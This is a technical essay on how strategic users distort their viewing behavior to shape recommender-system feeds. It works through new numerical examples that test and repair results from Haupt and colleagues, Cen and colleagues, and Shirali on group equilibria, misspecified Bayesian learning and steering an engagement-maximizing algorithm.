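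The plans are not best responses to the stated policy either. That policy already serves minority content to anyone who watches only minority content or nothing at all, so a minority member who avoids the other types gains nothing by watching items they don't enjoy. The example also assumes that the future counts twice as much as the cold start, so majority members would do better to watch slightly more mainstream content than they like. In April 2026, the research index EconPapers listed only the original date of February 2023 for the paper by Haupt and colleagues and showed no corrected version.

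Changing the numbers fixes much of the example. The calculations that follow are not from the paper. Suppose the majority's tastes for majority, mainstream and minority content are (1, 0.9, 0), and the minority's are (0, 0.9, 0.9). Each type of content makes up a third of the cold start, the minority is 45 percent of users, and W is 1.85.

Suppose the majority is myopic and the minority follows the plan (0, 0, 0.9), which avoids mainstream content but is otherwise truthful. Anyone who has watched minority content must then belong to the minority, so the platform serves them more of it. Anyone who has watched only majority or mainstream content must belong to the majority, so the platform serves them majority content.

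Blank records are the difficult case. A majority member leaves one with probability exp(−1.9/3), or 53 percent, and a minority member with probability exp(−0.9/3), or 74 percent. The minority therefore accounts for 53 percent of blank records but only 45 percent of users. The naive platform assumes that minority members enjoy 0.9 of minority content and that majority members enjoy all majority content. Under these assumptions, it still does better by serving minority content to everyone with a blank record.

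No minority member then wants to watch mainstream content. If they watch some and happen to see no minority content they like, their record looks like a majority member's. The table shows what a single member gets from different plans when everyone else keeps to their own plan. As in the original example, the platform treats anyone who has watched both mainstream and minority content as a minority member.

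| Share of mainstream content watched | Cold start | Later rounds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.300 | 1.665 | 1.965 |
| 0.45 | 0.450 | 1.493 | 1.943 |
| 0.9, all that they enjoy | 0.600 | 1.345 | 1.945 |

Minority members who watch all the mainstream content they enjoy gain 0.3 during the cold start, but face a 19 percent chance that the platform will classify them as majority members, for an expected loss of 0.32. Watching half as much is no better, because most of the added risk comes from the first few views. Majority members gain nothing by departing from their tastes, so these plans and this policy form a naive platform equilibrium.

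### A failure of coordination

With the same tastes and the same weight on the future, there is also an equilibrium in which everyone is myopic. If minority members watch the mainstream content they enjoy, the platform can no longer infer a user's group from a mainstream view. Its best recommendation for a user who has watched neither majority nor minority content is then mainstream content, which both groups enjoy 90 percent of the time. Minority members always get something they like as much as minority content, so they have no reason to hide their interest in the mainstream.

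| Outcome | Majority member | Minority member | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority avoids mainstream content | 1.501 | 1.965 | 1.710 |
| Platform serves everyone mainstream content | 2.298 | 2.265 | 2.283 |
| Everyone is myopic | 2.351 | 2.265 | 2.312 |

The average payoff is about 1.71 when the minority avoids mainstream content, compared with 2.31 when everyone is myopic. It would be much higher, at 2.28, even if the platform ignored the cold start and served everyone mainstream content. Haupt and colleagues also find that recommending only mainstream content comes close to the best possible result in their own version.

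The loss in the repaired example is a coordination failure: everyone would be better off in the other equilibrium, but no one can reach it alone. A minority member who starts watching mainstream content gets 1.945 instead of 1.965, because the platform still assumes that only the majority watches it. The platform has no reason to revise this assumption while minority members avoid that content. A platform that anticipated users' responses could secure the average of 2.31 by committing to the policy from the myopic equilibrium.

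A majority member loses more than a minority member (0.85 versus 0.30), although only the minority changes its behavior. The minority loses the mainstream content it gave up during the cold start. The majority loses because its blank records lead the platform to serve more than half of its members content they never enjoy. Measuring only the minority's losses in a population like this one would therefore miss most of the harm.

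Truthful play remains stable here because the example does not meet the theorem's conditions. The majority enjoys all of its own content, so its members cannot send a stronger signal by watching more. Some tastes are also 0, and the minority is indifferent between mainstream and minority content. If majority members enjoyed only 98 percent of their own content, they could send a stronger signal by watching the remaining 2 percent, but this would be worthwhile only if W were above about 17. Myopic play can therefore be stable at moderate weights on the future, even where the theorem rules it out for very patient users.

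### Which distortion appears

The repaired example supports the claim that a minority may avoid content it likes because the majority likes it too. It also supports the broader claim that strategic users exaggerate their differences from other groups, since the two groups no longer watch any of the same content. It does not support the claim that the minority watches minority content it does not enjoy, because avoiding mainstream content is enough to guarantee that a minority member gets minority content.

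Over-consumption appears when the platform serves *majority* content to people with blank records. Let the tastes be (1, 0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5, 0.9), with a minority of 30 percent and W still at 1.85. The minority is now too small for a blank record to suggest membership, so its members have to watch minority content to be identified. They watch all of it, including the tenth they do not enjoy, and they also watch the mainstream content they like. Watching that last tenth raises a member's payoff only from 0.898 to 0.905. The person in the TikTok survey who finished every video from the "correct" categories did much the same.

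If the platform treats a blank record as a sign of the minority, minority members avoid shared content so that they don't leave the wrong views on their record. If it treats a blank record as a sign of the majority, they watch more than they enjoy in order to leave enough views of the right kind.

With the other values unchanged, the repaired equilibrium exists only when W is in a narrow range, between about 1.74 and 1.88. Below this range, mainstream content is worth the risk to a minority member. Above it, majority members start watching mainstream items they do not enjoy to avoid leaving a blank record. The minority must also make up at least 44.3 percent of users, or the platform will stop serving minority content to people with blank records. The example shows that harmful distortion can occur even when interests are aligned, but it gives no reason to think that this particular pattern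 is common.

### Effects on other members of the group

Distortion can also affect people who share the distorter's tastes. In the repaired example, a minority member who watches everything they enjoy gets 2.265 if the other minority members do the same, but only 1.945 if the others avoid mainstream content, because the platform has then learned that people who watch mainstream content belong to the majority. Economists call an effect on someone else's payoff an *externality*.

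Haupt and colleagues claim that a negative externality of this kind holds generally when there are two groups. According to their theorem, if one group distorts in any naive platform equilibrium, and its members then become truthful and the platform adjusts its policy, a member who kept to the old, distorted plan would do at least as well as before. They reason that distortion leads the platform to overestimate how extreme the group's tastes are, so it recognizes fewer records as belonging to the group. In the repaired example, such a member gets 1.965 both before and after the change, which is the minimum the theorem allows.

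The theorem can fail for other tastes, as another new calculation shows. Suppose the majority's tastes are (1, 0.4, 0), the minority's are (0, 0.4, 1), the minority is 48 percent of users, and W is 1.55. In one naive platform equilibrium, the minority avoids mainstream content and follows the plan (0, 0, 1). The platform serves minority content to people with blank records, and each minority member gets 1.88.

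Now suppose the other minority members start watching the mainstream content they like. They leave fewer blank records, so most blank records come from the majority, and the platform responds to a blank record with majority content. Mainstream content is no longer a good compromise, because each group enjoys only 40 percent of it. The payoff of a minority member who keeps to the old plan falls from 1.88 to 0.77, although under the theorem it should not fall.

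The proof wrongly assumes that a group's truthfulness can only increase the number of records the platform attributes to the group. When members avoid shared content, they leave more blank records, which can make a blank record a sign of membership.

In this case, distortion helps the minority as a whole at the majority's expense. Minority members get 1.88 when they all distort and 0.91 when everyone is truthful, while the majority gets 1.04 and 2.02. The average is slightly lower with distortion, at 1.45 compared with 1.48. Whether one member's distortion harms or helps the others depends on how it changes the platform's treatment of ambiguous records, and the effect can differ between similar populations.

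### How much minority content the platform serves

A later paper, Haupt's *Preference Measurement Error, Concentration in Recommendation Systems, and Persuasion* (2025), puts limits on how far such effects can go. It again considers a benevolent platform that tries to tell a majority from a minority. The model leaves out users' strategies and takes the errors in the platform's information as given. Each user gets a payoff of 1 from their own group's content and 0 from the other group's.

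If the minority is a share α of users, the platform can end up serving minority content to any share of users from 0 to 2α. With no useful information, it serves everyone majority content. It reaches the upper limit by serving minority content to a group of users with the same ambiguous record. This makes sense only if at least half the group belongs to the minority, so the group can include at most one majority member for each minority member and cannot exceed 2α of all users. If the minority is 10 percent of users, its content could go to as many as 20 percent.

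This cannot happen if the errors are symmetric, meaning that each record has a mirror image that is as likely for the majority as the original is for the minority. If a record is strong enough evidence of minority membership for the platform to serve minority content, its mirror image is evidence of majority membership and is more common, because the majority is larger. The platform then serves minority content to at most a share α of users. Symmetric errors also leave the minority worse served than the majority, and if the majority's payoff is at its maximum, any change in these errors that lowers it also lowers the minority's payoff.

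In the repaired example, minority members are 45 percent of users, but the platform serves minority content to 74 percent. The recipients are all the minority members and every majority member whose record is blank. Their share is well above the 45 percent that symmetric errors would allow and below the limit of 90 percent. The asymmetry in errors comes from the users. When everyone is truthful, the platform serves minority content to at most 12 percent of users and mainstream content to many of the others.

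In the abstract of his doctoral thesis, *The Economic Engineering of Personalized Experiences*, Haupt (2025) suggests this kind of link between the two models. He writes that asymmetric errors may arise because users, to reduce the platform's mistakes about them, take actions they would otherwise avoid. A minority that works harder than the majority to be recognized can thus get more of its content recommended than its size would suggest. But a high share of minority content does not prove that the minority is doing well. In the repaired example, its members would prefer the truthful equilibrium, in which the platform serves far less of that content.

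### The importance of the blank record

In all these examples, the result depends on how the platform treats users who have watched nothing, or nothing informative. Such users are common in the model because its cold start is short. The shares pⱼ add up to 1 and no plan exceeds 1, so users watch at most one item on average before the platform classifies them permanently, whereas the user in Haupt and colleagues' illustration watched 63.

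A longer cold start makes avoidance much less attractive. If the cold start in the repaired example were ten times as long, minority members would be almost certain to leave some sign of their own tastes, and they would give up ten times as much enjoyment by avoiding mainstream content. They would avoid it only if W were above about 70, compared with 1.74 in the short version. This distortion is therefore most plausible when a platform draws lasting conclusions from very little behavior.

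The assumption that users do not remember their earlier choices also matters. A minority member who remembered watching one minority video would know that the platform had already identified them, and could then watch mainstream content without risk. Only users who had not yet watched a minority video would need to be careful.

The harm also persists because the platform stops learning after the cold start. In the repaired example, 29 percent of all users are majority members who are served minority content indefinitely and never enjoy it. A real platform would soon detect that they were skipping everything. It would also detect when it had mistaken a minority member for a majority member, so minority members would risk less by watching mainstream content during the cold start.

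## When a platform learns one user over time: better feeds and misleading data

The platform in Haupt and colleagues' model classifies each user after a short cold start and never revises the result. In *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms*, Cen and colleagues model a platform that keeps learning from one user indefinitely. A strategic user can get a better feed, and the platform can earn more as a result. But the platform's data then become unreliable for predicting what the user would do if the platform changed its algorithm or its user models.

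### The repeated game

The platform moves first, committing to a finite set of user models and an algorithm. Each user model, written q̂ᵢ, gives a probability for every response to every item, such as a 75 percent chance of a click on a horror film. The algorithm chooses recommendations based on the platform's current belief about which model is right. The user learns all of this, then chooses a fixed behavior rule q, which also gives a probability for every response to every item.

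At each step, the platform recommends an item Zₜ, the user responds with Bₜ, and the platform revises its belief μ by Bayes' rule:

μₜ₊₁(q̂ᵢ) = μₜ(q̂ᵢ) · q̂ᵢ(Bₜ | Zₜ) / ∑ⱼ μₜ(q̂ⱼ) · q̂ⱼ(Bₜ | Zₜ)

Every model starts with some weight. A model gains weight when it gave the observed response a higher probability than the other models did on average. If it gave that response a probability of zero, its weight falls to zero permanently.

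In one of Cen and colleagues' examples, the items are rides that Uber offers a driver, who can accept, reject or cancel them. In every version, the platform treats q as a fact about the user and does not consider that the user may have chosen q in response to the algorithm.

The user cares about the limiting payoff. If the platform's belief has settled at μ, the payoff from rule q is

Ū(μ, q) = E[ U(Z, B) − λ · TV(q, q-myopic) ]

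The second term is a penalty for effort. TV is the total variation distance, which for a choice between clicking and ignoring is the difference in click probability. λ sets how much effort each unit of difference takes. The platform's belief may never settle at a single point, so the user judges each rule by the worst belief the platform could hold in the long run and picks the rule that does best.

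The expectation covers only the items the platform recommends in the long run. Ignoring a comedy the user would enjoy takes effort only when a comedy turns up, so this effort almost disappears once comedies have left the feed. Enjoyment the user gave up while the platform was learning does not count. Distortion therefore carries a much smaller penalty here than in Haupt and colleagues' model, where users incur it during the cold start.

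### Where the platform's beliefs settle

A platform is *misspecified* if none of its user models matches the user's behavior. It then cannot learn the truth however much data it collects. Instead, its belief tends toward the model closest to the behavior, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

KL(q, q̂ᵢ) = E[ log( q(B | Z) / q̂ᵢ(B | Z) ) ]

The average is over the items the platform recommends and the user's responses to them. The divergence is zero if the model matches the user's behavior on those items, and infinite if the model assigns zero probability to something the user does.

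This measure follows from Bayes' rule. Each observation multiplies the odds between two models by the ratio of the response's probabilities under them. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and over many steps the average term approaches the difference between the models' divergences. The odds therefore shift exponentially fast toward the model with the smaller divergence.

The observations are not independent, because each recommendation depends on earlier clicks. Two works on misspecified learning, *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo, 2014) and *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019), handle such dependence in the same way. They subtract from each term its expected value given the history so far, then show that the average of the remainders converges to zero.

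The recommendations depend on the platform's belief, so the model that is closest when the feed is all horror may not be closest when it is all comedy. Cen and colleagues therefore use a theorem by Mira Frick, Ryota Iijima and Yuhta Ishii. They eliminate any model if one other model is closer at every belief the platform could hold. With fewer models left, fewer beliefs are possible, which may allow further eliminations. Once no more models can be eliminated, the platform's belief is certain to end up on those that remain. Often only one remains, and economists call this outcome a Berk-Nash equilibrium. If several remain, the platform may keep shifting between them, so the user prepares for the worst.

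### Horror films and comedies

Suppose a platform has four horror films and four comedies, and a user likes three of the horror films and one comedy. The user gets 1 for clicking on a film they like, −1 for clicking on one they dislike and 0 for ignoring a film. The platform gets 1 for any click. Cen and colleagues analyze this setting for catalogues of any size. The figures here and in the variations below are new calculations.

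The platform has three user models. The horror fan clicks on 75 percent of horror films and no comedies, the comedy fan does the reverse, and the omnivore clicks on 75 percent of everything. The algorithm recommends films in proportion to their estimated chance of a click, apart from an occasional random pick. The figures are calculated as if random picks were too rare to affect payoffs.

A myopic user clicks on all four films they like. Once they have clicked on both a horror film and a comedy, the platform can rule out the horror fan and the comedy fan, which leaves only the omnivore. It then recommends all eight films equally often. The user likes half of them, so the user and the platform each get 0.5 per recommendation.

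A strategic user ignores the comedies they like. Their responses to horror films don't help the platform tell whether they are a horror fan or an omnivore, because both models give those responses the same probabilities. But an ignored comedy has a probability of 1 under the horror-fan model and 0.25 under the omnivore model, so each one multiplies the odds in favor of the horror fan by four, and five multiply them by 1,024. The platform ends up recommending only horror. The user likes three in four of these films, so both sides get 0.75.

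In an evenly mixed feed, the strategic behavior has a divergence of 0.28 from the horror fan model, 0.97 from the omnivore and infinity from the comedy fan. The horror fan model is the closest, but it is wrong because the user does not treat all horror films alike. It still correctly predicts that the user will click on 75 percent of the recommended films overall.

Cen and colleagues prove that this pattern holds generally in their setting. If the user likes a larger share of one of the platform's categories than of the other, and random picks are rare enough, acting on true tastes is optimal only when everything the user likes is in one category. The user in this example acts strategically because one comedy they like puts their tastes in both categories.

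Whether this user distorts their clicks also depends on how rigid the platform's models are. Under the horror-fan model, the user never clicks on comedies, so a single click on one, even by accident, rules the model out permanently. Suppose instead that the horror-fan model allowed clicks on 2 percent of comedies, and the comedy-fan model allowed clicks on 2 percent of horror. The horror-fan model would then be the closest fit even for a myopic user, who clicks on a quarter of comedies. That user would get a feed of about 97 percent horror and a payoff of 0.74, and would have no reason to ignore the comedy they like. A tolerance of 1 percent would not be enough to produce this result.

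### Why the platform gains too

In this setting, the platform never does worse with a strategic user than with a myopic one, as long as its algorithm and models stay the same. The user's payoff is the number of clicks on liked films minus the number on disliked films, and the platform's is the total number of clicks, so the platform always gets at least as much as the user. A myopic user never clicks on a film they dislike, so the two payoffs are equal in that case. A strategic user does at least as well as a myopic one, and the platform does at least as well as the strategic user.

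Cen and colleagues extend this to any case where the two payoffs are identical, or differ only in that some items count negatively for the user and positively for the platform. They describe the user's strategy as a form of coordination. The user knows which feed would suit both sides and behaves in a way that leads the platform to it.

The gain can disappear if the platform values clicks differently from the user. Suppose advertising makes a comedy click worth 4 to the platform, while a horror click is still worth 1. A myopic user, who clicks on three horror films and one comedy in a feed of eight, then brings the platform 0.875 per recommendation. The strategic user brings it only 0.75. The platform loses from the user's strategic behavior whenever a comedy click is worth more than three times as much as a horror click.

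### Predicting the effect of a new algorithm

Suppose the platform now decides to recommend toxic content less often. Its toxicity filter flags the three horror films the user likes and the three comedies they dislike, and it multiplies each flagged film's chance of recommendation by 0.1. The table gives the payoff per recommendation, for user and platform alike, if the platform learns about the user from scratch under each algorithm.

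| Films the user clicks on | Feed | Original algorithm | With toxicity filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four they like | Mixed | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Three horror films | Horror | 0.75 | 0.23 |
| One comedy | Comedy | 0.25 | 0.77 |

In a filtered horror feed, the one film the user dislikes takes up most of the feed, and the share of the three films they like falls to 0.3/1.3, or 23 percent. In a filtered comedy feed, the one film they like has a share of 1/1.3, or 77 percent, and the three they dislike make up the rest. The strategic user therefore switches from clicking only on horror to clicking only on the comedy they used to ignore.

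The platform could not have foreseen this from its data, which contained no comedy clicks. Someone who dislikes all comedies could have produced the same data. If the platform applies its horror-fan model to the new algorithm, it predicts that clicks will stay at 0.75. That is close to the true 0.77, but only by luck, since the platform expects the clicks to be on horror films.

In Cen and colleagues' own example, the user likes half of the comedies, and the platform also gets the direction of the change wrong. With four films of each kind and the same filter, the true payoff rises from 0.75 to about 0.91. The platform predicts a slight fall, because the filter makes random comedies a slightly larger share of the feed and the platform expects no clicks on them. It might well reject a change that would have helped both the user and the platform.

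These examples do not show how much of the error is due to strategy, because the platform's models are so coarse. The platform mispredicts the myopic user even when it changes nothing, expecting an omnivore to click 75 percent of the time and getting 50 percent. Cen and colleagues therefore prove a second result for a platform whose models cover nearly every possible behavior, with click probabilities for each item on a fine grid. For any algorithm, they construct a user and a second algorithm, as similar to the first as one likes, for which the platform's error is at least

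√( ζ² − 4(β − α) )

apart from an arbitrarily small amount. Here ζ is the largest difference in the platform's payoff between two possible user behaviors, and α and β are lower and upper bounds on the variance of that payoff. When the variance hardly changes with behavior, the error is about as large as an error can be.

This guarantee is weaker than it looks. If the platform counts clicks, as in the film example, the variance is 0 for someone who always clicks and 0.25 for someone who clicks half the time. Then 4(β − α) is 1 and ζ is at most 1, so the formula guarantees nothing. The proof also relies on an unusual user, who likes outcomes that are very good or very bad for the platform but dislikes those in between. Cen and colleagues adjust this user's tastes until the two extremes are almost equally attractive, so that a tiny change in the algorithm makes the user switch from one to the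 other.

Such a jump in the platform's payoff cannot happen when its models are fine-grained and it shares the user's payoff. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and a new algorithm changes at most 1 percent of recommendations, the payoff from any given behavior changes by at most 0.01. The best payoff the user can reach therefore also changes by at most 0.01, so the platform's payoff forecast stays close to the truth. With fine-grained models, a small change can cause a large error about *payoffs* only if the platform's interests conflict with the user's.

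Errors about *content* can be large even when revenue barely changes. In the film example, suppose the filter multiplies the flagged films' chances by 0.34. A horror feed is then slightly better for the user, and clicks average 0.505. At 0.33, a comedy feed is slightly better, and clicks average 0.503. This small change in the filter switches the platform's data from almost all horror to almost all comedy. A platform that used these data to decide how many comedies to license would be badly misled.

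Unlike with a strategic user, the forecast for a myopic user becomes reliable as the models become more detailed. Cen and colleagues show that the error is then at most √s · (2L + 1) · √|B|, where s is the spacing of the grid, L measures how strongly the new algorithm responds to changes in the platform's belief, and |B| is the number of possible responses. With two responses and L = 1, a spacing of 0.0001 limits the error to 0.04. A spacing of 0.01 limits it only to 0.42, which is too high to guarantee much, and even that spacing requires about ten quadrillion models for eight films. The difference between myopic and strategic users therefore holds in theory, but no platform would use this method with a grid fine enough to benefit from it.

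A platform could instead try to correct its data by working out what users want and how they would respond to each possible algorithm. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2018), in *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation*, take this approach to algorithms that make consequential decisions about people. They model people's incentives to manipulate the algorithm and obtain decision rules that remain stable even when everyone knows them. They tested the approach in a large field experiment in Kenya.

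Cen and colleagues doubt that this would work on a social network, where users differ widely and the number of possible feeds is enormous. In many decision systems, nearly everyone wants the same decision, such as approval of a loan, so their incentives are easy to guess. Predicting how a recommender's users will distort their behavior is harder because it requires knowing each user's tastes, which are what the recommender is meant to learn.

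### When more user models make things worse

Adding user models usually helps a learning system, because it can still use the old ones. Cen and colleagues show that adding models can fail to help when users are strategic. In their example, the user instead likes two of the four horror films and one comedy, and the platform's three models assume clicks on 99 percent of the relevant films rather than 75 percent.

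As before, the user does best by ignoring the comedy. They then get a horror feed and a payoff of 0.5, compared with 0.375 from clicking on everything they like. Now the platform adds a fourth model, a casual user who clicks on half of all films. Someone who clicks on half of the horror films and no comedies is closer to this casual user than to a horror fan, who clicks on almost every horror film. If the user still ignores the comedy, the platform therefore shows them a mixed feed, and they click on only two films in eight, for a payoff of 0.25.

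To be sure of looking like a horror fan again, the user would have to click on about 85 percent of horror films, including 70 percent of those they dislike, for a payoff of about 0.15. They do better to act on their true tastes, which gives them 0.375. The platform's payoff also falls from 0.5 to 0.375, because the new model has removed the user's means of getting a better feed.

A myopic user with the same tastes gives the platform a payoff of 0.375 with or without the fourth model. Cen and colleagues state more generally that extra models cannot hurt a platform whose users are myopic. But this follows directly from their assumption that, for any fixed behavior, more models never lower the platform's payoff.

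The film example violates that assumption. With three models, the platform gives a myopic user who likes two horror films and no comedies a horror feed worth 0.5. With the fourth model added, it classifies them as a casual user and gives them a mixed feed worth 0.25. At least part of the harm in this example therefore comes from adding a bad model, which can hurt myopic users too.

Cen and colleagues' general proof avoids this problem. It starts with a platform that has only one user model, so its recommendations never change and the user has no reason to distort their behavior. The platform then adds a model that fits the user's true behavior better but leads it to recommend items the user likes much less. To keep the old feed, the user has to act differently, which lowers the platform's payoff. Cen and colleagues admit that the construction is contrived, but they think the principle is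 general: a user may depend on the platform misreading them in a convenient way, and a more accurate model can correct that misreading.

In the film example, the problem would disappear if the platform learned a separate click probability for each film, because it could then find every film the user likes and recommend only those. The user would get a payoff of 1 by acting on their true tastes and could not do better by acting differently. But as a platform moves from three models toward this level of detail, things may get worse before they get better.

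### One user or many

Haupt and colleagues find that strategic behavior can hurt a platform that wants exactly what its users want, while Cen and colleagues prove that it cannot. Both results are correct because the two groups hold different things fixed.

Cen and colleagues fix the platform's algorithm and user models before the user acts, so one person's clicks affect only that person's feed and don't change how the platform interprets anyone else's clicks. The group model gives the same result when the platform's policy is fixed. In the repaired example with a majority and a minority, a minority member who avoids mainstream content then gets a slightly higher payoff, and the platform also benefits.

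In the group model, the loss arises because the platform fits its policy to data from many users who all distort their behavior in the same way, and no user can change that policy alone.

The same thing could happen on the film platform if it used one group of users' records to build models for the next group. Suppose thousands of people like three horror films and one comedy, and all of them ignore the comedy. The platform finds no one who watches mostly horror with an occasional comedy, so it has no reason to add a model for such people, and it keeps the crude categories that made ignoring the comedy worthwhile. A newcomer with the same tastes would still get a mixed feed and a payoff of 0.5 for clicking on the comedy, so they have the same reason to ignore it.

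As in the naive platform equilibrium, the film platform sees no sign of a problem in its own data, since it expects clicks on 75 percent of its recommendations and gets them. A platform that never changed its algorithm or reused its data could ignore the problem, but Cen and colleagues point out that platforms commonly train later algorithms on the data they have. An aligned platform can therefore benefit from each user's strategy today and still lose when it trains its next system on all users' data.

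### Users who misunderstand the algorithm

The user in this model knows the algorithm and every user model the platform has. Cen and colleagues say that imperfect knowledge would only make the effects they describe worse, but leave the analysis to future work. The film example suggests that whether it makes them worse depends on what the user gets wrong.

Some users do not realize that their clicks affect their recommendations, so they act on their true tastes. They get a mixed feed and a payoff of 0.5. Their feed is worse than an informed strategic user's, but their clicks accurately record what they like, so the platform does not get misleading data.

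Other users may be wrong about the platform's categories. Suppose a user thinks two of the three horror films they like are funny enough to count as comedies, and ignores them along with the real comedy. The platform still learns that the user is a horror fan and provides a horror feed, but the user now clicks on only one film in four. Both sides get 0.25, half of what they would get if the user were myopic. The proof that strategic behavior never hurts an aligned platform fails when the user misunderstands how the platform works.

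A user may also know the categories but not how strictly the platform applies them. Someone who ignores comedies despite liking them may click on one without realizing that a single click permanently rules out the horror-fan model. If they then go back to ignoring comedies, the feed stays mixed and they click on three films out of eight, for a payoff of 0.375, which is less than if they had never tried ignoring comedies.

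Such mistakes are likely in practice because real users have to rely on folk theories of how the algorithm works. Users with the wrong theory can keep making sacrifices for a better feed that they never get.

What users know also affects how a platform can test a change. Instead of using old data, it could try the toxicity filter on a few users without telling them. If they kept clicking only on their three horror films, clicks would fall to 0.23, and the platform would probably abandon the filter. A longer test would give them time to notice and adapt, but they still couldn't get the comedy feed, because their earlier horror clicks have permanently ruled out the comedy-fan model. Their best option would be to click on everything they like and get a mixed feed, for a payoff of 0.5. Only a test on new users who understood the filter would show the true long-run figure of 0.77.

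## Users who commit in advance and users who act together

In the models so far, the platform sets its rule first and each user responds alone. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025), users instead commit to their behavior first, and an algorithm responds to it. Fedorova and colleagues study groups of users who jointly misstate their tastes to improve the recommendations other people receive.

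### Deciding to start and failing to stop

Shirali builds the conflict between impulse and reflection into the game by splitting each choice into two steps. The user's reflective side, which psychologists call system 2, decides whether to engage with an item. The impulsive side, system 1, then determines how long the engagement lasts.

In one of the paper's examples, a person at work wants calm music but is also a fan of a singer whose songs distract them. In the evening, the same person may want those songs. The model therefore defines a user's type by what they want from a session, so one person can be different types at different times.

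There are two kinds of content. Everyone stays longer with content a, the singer's songs, than with content b, the calm music. Call the average lengths L(a) and L(b). Working listeners still get more out of calm music, so r(b) is greater than r(a), where r is the reward from engaging with a recommendation. Relaxing listeners get more out of the singer's songs. The total payoffs are

User: ∑ₜ γᵗ⁻¹ r(sₜ), counting only the recommendations they accept

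Algorithm: ∑ₜ βᵗ⁻¹ yₜ

Here sₜ is the item recommended at step t, and yₜ is the length of the engagement, which is zero if the user refuses. The user discounts each further step by a factor γ and the algorithm by a factor β, both below 1. The algorithm maximizes listening time, regardless of how much the user values that time.

The reflective side commits to a probability f of accepting content a whenever it is recommended, and always accepts the content it prefers. The algorithm is given how common each type is and which strategy each type follows, and it uses Bayes' rule to infer a user's type from what the user accepts and refuses. Shirali justifies giving the algorithm these strategies by pointing to the amount of behavioral data that platforms hold. Unlike the platform in a naive platform equilibrium, this algorithm interprets behavior correctly.

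### Steering with a threat

Suppose working listeners make up a share λ of sessions. The algorithm will open with calm music if

λ · (L(b) − f · L(a)) / (1 − βf) ≥ m

where m is the listening time it would gain from everyone else by opening with the singer's songs instead. The bracket is the time it loses on each working listener by offering songs they accept only with probability f. The division by 1 − βf allows for repeated mistakes, because a working listener who accepts a song looks like a relaxing one and gets another. Shirali calls the values of f that satisfy this condition the *steerable set*. The set contains at least one value if λ · L(b) ≥ m, which means that the group can steer the algorithm by refusing the songs every time.

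The numerical cases that follow are new calculations. Suppose an accepted recommendation leads to 10 tracks on average for the singer and 5 for calm music, 70 percent of sessions are working sessions, and relaxing listeners would refuse calm music. Then m is 0.3 × 10 = 3. If working listeners refuse the singer's songs, the corresponding figure for calm music is 0.7 × 5 = 3.5, which is larger, so the algorithm opens with calm music. With β at 0.5, it would still do so if working listeners accepted the singer's songs one time in eleven.

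The working listeners never have to refuse anything, because the algorithm responds to their commitment to refuse the songs by not offering them. Commitment is therefore most valuable to impatient listeners, who might otherwise accept a song if one came up. The relaxing listeners are worse off, because each of them now has to refuse calm music once to get the songs, or put up with calm music for the whole session.

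With these listening times, working listeners must make up at least two thirds of sessions if relaxing listeners refuse calm music. Shirali notes that, for a given positive m, an algorithm that looks further ahead is easier to steer, because weaker refusals are enough. But m itself can increase with the algorithm's foresight. If relaxing listeners accept calm music, the algorithm never learns that they would stay longer with the songs, and a far-sighted algorithm gives this lasting loss more weight. At β = 0.9, working listeners would then have to make up 91 percent of sessions, compared with 50 percent if the algorithm ignored the future.

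### How much foresight steering takes

When the steerable set is empty, the algorithm opens with the singer's songs. This happens in the example if working listeners account for only 30 percent of sessions. They can still get calm music by refusing the first song, because relaxing listeners never refuse one, so a single refusal identifies them. They have two options:

- Accept the songs every time, for r(a)/(1 − γ).
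- Refuse the first one and get calm music from then on, for γ · r(b)/(1 − γ).

Refusing is better if γ > r(a)/r(b). Accepting some songs and refusing others is never better than both. Shirali restates the threshold as a planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of recommendations a person takes into account. Refusal is worthwhile if

1/(1 − γ) > r(b) / (r(b) − r(a))

If calm music is worth 1 and the songs are worth 0.8, the listener can give up 0.8 once to gain 0.2 on each later recommendation. This is worthwhile only if the listener looks more than five recommendations ahead.

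A listener with a shorter horizon accepts every song. Their record looks the same as a relaxing listener's, so the algorithm never learns that they want something else. Over 100 recommendations, their total payoff is 80, while someone who refuses the first song gets 99. The gap grows by 0.2 with each further recommendation. Shirali describes this as the algorithm aligning the user to its objective, even though the user moves first.

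The closer the two rewards are, the further ahead the listener has to look, but the less harm each unwanted recommendation does. If the songs were worth 0.95, the listener would have to look 20 recommendations ahead, but would lose only 0.05 each time by failing to do so. If they were worth 0.2, a horizon of 1.25 would be enough. Content that is worth nothing to the reflective side requires no foresight, because a myopic user has no reason to accept it.

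The threshold applies only when the steerable set is empty. Shirali states as a corollary that a working listener's total loss stays bounded if and only if their horizon exceeds the threshold, but the proof is for a case in which such listeners are a small part of the population. In the 70 percent example, even the most impatient working listener gets calm music from the start.

### A button that costs something to press

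A user who refuses a song sends a clear signal but misses the whole song. Shirali therefore adds a button for showing disinterest. Pressing it has no direct benefit and lowers the user's payoff by c, for instance through the trouble of an extra click. Because the algorithm takes the click as input, the user can reveal their type while still accepting some of the songs.

Clicking the button is not enough, because an algorithm that maximizes listening time will keep offering the songs to a listener it has identified as being at work, as long as they accept often enough. In the example, the songs lead to twice as many tracks played as calm music, so a patient user's best strategy is to click it and commit to accepting the songs slightly less than half the time. In general, the limit on the acceptance rate is the ratio ρ = L(b)/L(a).

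On the first recommendation, the listener then gets about ρ · r(a) − c instead of nothing. The required horizon falls to

[ r(b) − (ρ · r(a) − c) ] / [ r(b) − r(a) ]

With c = 0.05, this is 0.65/0.2 = 3.25 recommendations instead of 5. The table gives total payoffs for three levels of patience.

| γ | Horizon | Always accept | Refuse the songs | Press and accept just under half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
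| 0.5 | 2 | 1.60 | 1.00 | 1.35 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 3.20 | 3.00 | 3.35 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 8.00 | 9.00 | 9.35 |

The button keeps the listener with a horizon of four from giving in. The least patient listener still gives in, and the most patient one benefits slightly.

The button helps less as the content becomes more compulsive. If one of the singer's songs led to 60 tracks instead of 10, a working listener could accept the song only one time in twelve. That is worth about 0.07, barely more than the effort of clicking, and the required horizon would fall only from 5 to 4.9. If the effort of clicking exceeded ρ · r(a), nobody would use the button.

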